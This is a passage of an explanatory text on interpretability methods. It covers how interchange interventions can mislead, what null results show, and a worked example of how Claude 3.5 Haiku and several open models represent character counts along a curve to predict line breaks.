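Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the second kind in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They used a network simple enough to check by hand. An input $x$ produces three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. In ordinary runs, $x$ reaches the output only through $h_3$, because the output does not depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always 0.

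Let the base be $x = 1$ and the source $x = -1$, and swap the component along $(1, 1, 0)$. The new activation is

$$(1, 0, 1) + (-1, -1, 0) = (0, -1, 1),$$

and the output is $-2 + 1 = -1$, exactly what the source would give. The swap works for any two values of $x$, so its interchange accuracy is 100%, and yet it never touches $h_3$, the only value that carries $x$ to the output in an ordinary run. The difference between the two runs in $h_1$ determines the size of the edit, and $h_2$ transmits the edit to the output. The content of the claim is right, but its location and format are wrong.

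Removal doesn't expose the mistake. If $x$ is equally often +1 and −1, the average component along $(1, 1, 0)$ is 0, so removing the component sets it to 0. This turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output becomes 0, as it also does for $x = -1$. A researcher who ran both tests would conclude that the direction is sufficient to change the output and necessary for producing it, even though the network doesn't use it.

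The researcher can expose this problem by splitting the direction into the part that later computation uses and the part that it does not use, then swapping only the part that it uses. Here that part is $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap no longer has any effect. If the researcher had chosen $h_3$, later computation would use the whole direction, so the swap would still work.

The control is easiest to apply among the neurons of an MLP. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them, and a matrix maps them to the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on anything later. These dimensions also create many opportunities for such mistakes. In the residual stream, many components read each activation, and few directions have no effect at all. The researcher can instead check whether the edit moves the activation along directions in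 which it hardly varies in ordinary runs, as $h_2$ does.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues show that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it may reject good explanations. They also argue that the illusions found in real language models came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. That may well be right, and it matters for judging how common the problem is. But perfect interchange accuracy can be misleading, as it is for the three-value network, and Muratore and Mathis still list this among the measure's limitations in 2026.

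### What a null result shows

The sum 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If a model uses a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In the *MIB* benchmark, the results for this variable are at chance in Gemma 2 2B and show only faint signs of success in Llama 3.1 8B. *MIB* leaves open whether the models have no such variable or encode it in a non-linear format, such as an onion representation.

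The carry could easily be the wrong variable to test. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add numbers by combining positions on circles. If they are right, the circle with a period of 100 would give both digits of 42 at once, without a carry. A test of their account would swap the position on the circle instead of the carry.

The location could also be wrong, because the benchmark's methods tried only the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. The output measure may also be partly responsible. At one layer, Muratore and Mathis found that a swap produced exactly the right sum in 46.3% of cases. When they compared only the scores of the two relevant sums, one with a carry and one without, the right one scored higher in 71.3% of cases. Some swaps evidently changed which of those two sums scored higher, even though the model then wrote a different number. The second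 figure has a higher baseline because there are only two answers to choose between.

We know the reason for one failure in Grant and colleagues' counting networks. Their two-layer transformers without positional encodings don't keep a running count. They recompute the count from the tokens at each step, adding 1 for every demonstration token and subtracting 1 for every response token. The claim that these networks store a running count therefore has the wrong content, and no choice of format would fix it. For other failures, Grant and colleagues changed the format by replacing the rotation in DAS with a general linear map.

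After a null result, the researcher should first check that the test could have succeeded. The model must be able to do the task, and the output measure must change when she changes the prompt itself. The subspace search should also succeed on a variable she knows is there, as it did in Csordás and colleagues' control networks. Muratore and Mathis note that the published DAS results came from fewer training updates than their own, so some low scores may be due to stopping the search too early.

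The researcher should vary location next, because she can test it without settling the format. At each layer and position, she swaps the whole activation between two inputs that differ in the variable. If the swap has no effect, then probably no subspace of that activation has an effect in ordinary runs, unless a backup component is compensating or the variable is spread over several positions. Trying every location by hand is slow, so *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to do part of the search.

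At the locations that remain, she should try other variables before other formats, because a sufficiently flexible format can make the wrong variable appear to work. In Othello-GPT, relabelling the discs "mine" and "yours" was enough, without a new format.

The researcher should change the format only after that, first to a subspace of more dimensions, then to a general linear map, then to a particular curve, and finally to a trained non-linear map. At each step, she should also apply the method to a network with random weights.

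If nothing works, the researcher can report what she has excluded. For grammatical number, she might write: "In this model, over these phrases, no subspace of up to 16 dimensions at the subject noun or the last word before the verb, in any layer, beat a random subspace by more than five percentage points in how often it changed the verb as predicted." She isn't claiming that the model lacks the variable, and another researcher can refute her claim by finding one such subspace that exceeds that margin.

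## A complete example: counting characters in a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, with a newline character at the end of each line. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict newlines in the right places, although its input tokens aren't labelled with their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. We can use their results to specify almost every part of a representational claim.

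### Content: four quantities

In the main example, the lines are 50 characters wide, and the unfinished line ends in "also called" after 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop. That would bring the line to 52 characters, so it has to break before the word. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where Haiku represents it |
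|---|---|---|
| Token length | 6 for "called", without its space | At each token, from the embedding onwards |
| Characters so far | 42 | At the current token |
| Line width | 50 | At the newlines |
| Characters remaining | 8 | At the current token, in later layers |

The width never appears in the text, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. If a line stopped at 47 characters and the next word would have added 6, the width is between 47 and 52. To get labelled data, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

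The researchers first tried to understand the task with decoders and patching alone, and made little progress. They had not separated the character count from the line width, so they used some decoders to test for a mixture of the two, which the model doesn't represent cleanly. They didn't expect the width to be represented only at the newlines. They had also begun by testing for a representation along a single straight line. They therefore had the wrong content, location and format at once, and couldn't tell from a low score which to change.

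The researchers made more progress with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features can span several layers. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raise or lower which others on one prompt. The graph showed separate features for the count and the width, which together activated features for the characters remaining. Dozens of features still looked vaguely "about newlines" when the researchers read the texts that activated them. Their roles became clear only when the researchers used the rewrapped prose to plot each feature against the count.

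The activations might instead represent the number of tokens since the last newline, which rises with the number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among the 150 possible character counts, and its typical error was 5 characters. If token lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, an estimate based only on the number of tokens would typically be off by $2.5\sqrt{16} = 10$ characters after 16 tokens, so the activations probably hold more than a token count. A direct test would compare lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters.

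Line width is harder to rule out. In the rewrapped prose, a count of 140 can occur only in a line at least that wide, so the average activation for 140 may also contain information about wide lines. Some dictionary features mix count and width. Of three features that are active at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one is active at every width, another is more active in wide lines, and the third is more active in lines that are nearly full. Computing the averages separately for each width would show how much of the apparent count signal is due to width.

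### Format: a curve in six dimensions

A linear decoder fitted to the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) recovers the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. It would be natural to conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line. But if the counts were evenly spaced along a half-circle, the best linear decoder would have an $R^2$ of

$$\frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986 .$$

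A strongly curved encoding could therefore produce this score. The score is much higher than the 0.66 for the weekday circle because the two ends of the scale stay apart on a half-circle.

Gurnee and colleagues found the shape by averaging the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and computing the principal components of the 150 averages. The first six components capture 95% of the variance. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The count is a one-dimensional variable represented along a curve that spans about six dimensions.

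Ten features from the dictionary cover this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At most counts two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this arrangement "tiling". When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with similar ranges, so the ranges are less likely to be an accident of one training run.

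#### Why not one dimension, or 150?

If 150 character counts are equally spaced along a straight line, the first and last are 149 steps apart. If each step is large enough to stand out from noise, the activation for a long line of text has to be far larger than the one for a short line of text. The rescaling before each layer would also remove most of that difference in magnitude. On a curve, the counts can stay at a similar distance from the origin and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

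If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, they would also be hard to compare. An attention head would score them by their product, so 42 characters in a line of width 50 would score 2,100 and 72 characters in a line of width 80 would score 5,760, although both lines have room for 8 more characters. No threshold on that product could detect a nearly full line at every width.

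With 150 perpendicular directions, one for each count, the model could distinguish every count. But this would use many dimensions needed for other information, and small errors would be as bad as large ones, because the direction for 42 would be no more similar to the direction for 43 than to the one for 142. Six dimensions are a compromise in which neighbouring counts have similar representations and distant ones don't.

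#### The ringing pattern

Because of this compromise, the cosine similarity between the average activations for two counts falls from 1 to below zero as the counts move apart, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after the ripples that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing. They found it in the average activations, the decoder weights and the feature directions.

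A small model shows where it comes from. Treat the counts as if they went round in a loop, so that 150 is next to 1, and place count $c$ at

$$v(c) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big), \qquad \theta = \tfrac{2\pi c}{150}.$$

Each of these vectors has length 1. The similarity between two counts that are $d$ apart is

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\varphi + 2\cos 2\varphi}{5}, \qquad \varphi = \tfrac{2\pi d}{150}.$$

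| Distance between counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-dimensional curve | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Single circle | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 150 perpendicular directions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity rebounds only on the five-dimensional curve. On a straight line, similarity measured from the midpoint is always 1 or −1. Unlike the linear decoder's $R^2$ or the classifier's error, ringing is therefore evidence against all three simpler formats.

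Gurnee and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting with vectors that were similar only to their neighbours, which is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. The best five-dimensional approximation of these vectors showed ringing. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest, and got the same pattern. Their description of the rippled shape as optimal depends on these assumptions about which counts should be similar.

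### Location: the heads that build the count

A single attention head could in principle count characters exactly. Suppose it gives every token since the last newline the same small weight $\alpha$ and gives the remaining weight to the newline. If the newline's value is zero and each token's value is its length $\ell_j$ along one direction, the head's output is

$$\alpha\ell_1 + \alpha\ell_2 + \dots + \alpha\ell_n = \alpha \times \text{characters so far}.$$

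This works only up to $1/\alpha$ tokens, because the weights can't add up to more than one, and it produces a straight line.

Haiku's heads use a less exact method. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the newline. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The amount of attention on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head's output corresponds to that number times an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens.

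Gurnee and colleagues describe a layer 0 head that attends to the newline for about four tokens. During those tokens, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. After that, its output defaults to a count of about 40. Short tokens shift it towards 10 to 35, and long tokens shift it the other way.

Other heads switch at different points in the line of text. In layer 0, each important head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Predicting the count from the five main heads in layer 0 gives an $R^2$ of 0.93. Using eleven heads from layers 0 and 1 raises the $R^2$ to 0.97, because the layer 1 heads refine the first estimate. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs. The finished count is located in the residual stream after layer 1, but no single head writes it, so a search that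 patched one head at a time could easily have missed most of the mechanism.

### Location: the heads that compare it with the width

Later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. The query comes from the current token, which holds the count $i$, and the key comes from an earlier newline, which holds the width $k$. The head's query and key matrices rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset $\varepsilon$. For a single circle, the score would be

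$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i+\varepsilon-k)}{150},$$

which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. For a curve made of several circles, the head has to rotate each by the matching amount. Not every curve allows this. The curves from the simulation generally have no linear map that slides all the points along by the same distance, but Haiku's curve does, approximately. So the format matters to the computation, and the word "curve" alone would leave out the property that makes the comparison possible.

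The evidence comes from decoders for the 150 counts and the 150 widths. In the residual stream, the decoder weights for a count are most similar to those for the equal width, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the boundary head's matrices transform them, they are most similar to those for a slightly larger width, and the cosine is close to 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

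The cosine of 1 needs careful interpretation because the angles between a head's queries and keys depend on the choice of coordinates, though the head's attention does not. Gurnee and colleagues measured each boundary head's attention to the newline and found that it peaks at a particular number of characters remaining, as expected from the rotation.

One such head isn't enough, because the first has similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads have different offsets and vary most in the ranges where the first is ambiguous. Together, three heads trace a curve for the number of characters remaining, and two components account for 92% of the curve's variance. The number remaining covers a shorter range than the count, which may be why it needs fewer dimensions.

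About 90% of the way through the network, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On individual tokens, a boundary fitted to the averages predicted newlines with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error comes from using the true next word as the label, since Haiku may have predicted a different one. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

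### Use: removal, substitution and misleading characters

The removal test set the activation's six leading components for the count to zero in one early layer, and compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count components greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise. The small effect on other tokens suggests that not many other variables share these six dimensions. If many did, predictions of ordinary words should have suffered too.

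The substitution test changes the count to a chosen value. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count $c$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, setting the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" to keep the two consistent. If the model uses the count, the newline should become likely once $c$ is above 40, since the next word takes up ten of the 50 characters. They tried a range of values for $c$, once with the whole average and once with only its part in the six dimensions. The six-dimensional edit was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

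This is a good test of the curve because every intermediate value of $c$ has its own average, so the edit follows the curve instead of cutting across it. Using a single prompt is a weakness of the test. A similar substitution in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also changed the newline prediction on the same prompt.

The third test changed the text instead of the activations. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to "@@" in a git diff, a format that lists changes to computer code. There, "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the same heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed.

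The next test used 180 pairs of characters, half of which repeated one character. Most pairs lowered the newline's probability only moderately from 0.79, and the newline usually stayed the top prediction. A few disrupted this prediction badly, and most of those were symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to reduce its probability more.

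Because no one edited an activation, this result can't come from an activation that no real text produces. Another possible explanation is that symbols from code suggest the text is no longer wrapped prose, which would make a newline less likely even with a correct count. Decoding the count and the width after each insertion would distinguish the two explanations and show which quantity had changed.

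### The same count in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so replications have to use other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters to repeat the decoding and the search for a curve.

| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of linear decoder | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
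| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The curve appears again, most clearly in the models with high decoder scores. The location is different, because the best layer is never one of the first two. The format matches only in part, since three components are usually enough. GPT-2 has a weak encoding and also does poorly at the task. Even its largest version predicts only 19.7% of the newlines, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain which models learn to count.

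With a single line width, once the model has seen a few lines, the characters remaining are always 150 minus the characters so far, so no decoder can tell the two variables apart. The single width may also help explain the missing dimensions, because any part of Haiku's six-dimensional curve that comes from differences in line width would disappear. T-Tech could test this by wrapping the same documents at several widths.

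T-Tech also measured how fast the curve turns in its first two principal components. In the three models with the highest decoder scores, a full turn takes about 155 characters, close to the width of the lines. That match may come from the analysis rather than the model, because when similarity depends mainly on the distance between two counts, the principal components look like waves whose lengths depend on the range of counts included. Repeating the calculation with only the first 75 counts would show whether the figure of 155 depends on that range.

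These results are all correlational. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) adds interventions in Llama-3.1-8B. Its linear decoder also did best at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and three components held 96.8% of the variance between averages. Removing those components made the model place newlines much further from the correct position at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. So a second model, from a different developer, also depends on this subspace.

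They then asked whether a cleaner curve would make the model better at the task. They trained one copy to predict newlines and another only to bring its layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit of an ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in placing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained to predict newlines | 0.73 | 4.6 characters |
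| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 characters |

Training on the helix alone nearly halved the error, which suggests that the helix plays a part in the task. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must have changed something else that matters more. The version with the lower error also has the less perfect helix. The helix therefore describes part of what Llama uses fairly well, but a more perfect helix does not mean more accurate counting.

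Results on other counting tasks are mixed. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For the nesting depth of brackets and the column of a table, one component accounted for more than 90% of the variance between averages. They interpret this as a replication of the curve, but it looks more like a different format, because a curve that ripples through six dimensions can't have nearly all its variance along one line. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 differs clearly, so the main component may separate "no brackets" from "some brackets" without counting them. They found no ordered curve for the size of numbers.

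Models may use a similar comparison step in other tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which a model must end a sentence at a requested length. Three heads in layer 18 read the requested length, and their combined output is largest just before the sentence reaches it. These heads resemble the boundary heads, but the size of a head's output doesn't by itself show what the output does.

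### The finished claim

With example thresholds, the formation claim for Haiku is:

> When Claude 3.5 Haiku processes prose wrapped at 15 to 150 characters, a linear decoder can recover the number of characters since the last newline from the residual stream after layer 1 at each token. For counts from 1 to 150, its $R^2$ is at least 0.95. In layer 2, the average activations for the 150 counts lie on a curve, and six dimensions hold at least 90% of their variance.

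The second sentence is necessary because the linear decoder would pass equally well on a straight line. The use claim is:

> In at least ___ of runs over the same inputs, replacing the count in those six dimensions in three adjacent early layers changes the probability of a newline the way a line of the new length would.

| Entry | Support |
|---|---|
| Variable | Good. The attribution graph and the boundary heads separate the count from the width, though the averages may still mix them. |
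| Curved format | Good. The averages, decoder weights and dictionary features agree, and several open models have a similar curve. |
| Six dimensions | Haiku only. Three are usually enough in open models, on text with a single width. |
| Layer 1 | Haiku only. The best layers elsewhere range from 3 to 18. |
| Input distribution | Artificially wrapped prose. Natural documents also contain headings, lists and lines that end early. |
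| Effect of removal | Good. It harms newline prediction in both Haiku and Llama. |
| Effect of substitution | One prompt in one model. |
| Share of runs | Unknown. |

The last entry must stay blank because a share can't be calculated from one prompt. To fill it in, a researcher would choose a threshold and repeat the substitution on a few hundred documents that were wrapped by their authors, varying the line width and the length of the next word. For each document, she would predict the count at which the newline should become more likely than the next word. She would then record how often Haiku switches within five characters of that prediction, since five characters is the typical error of the count itself.
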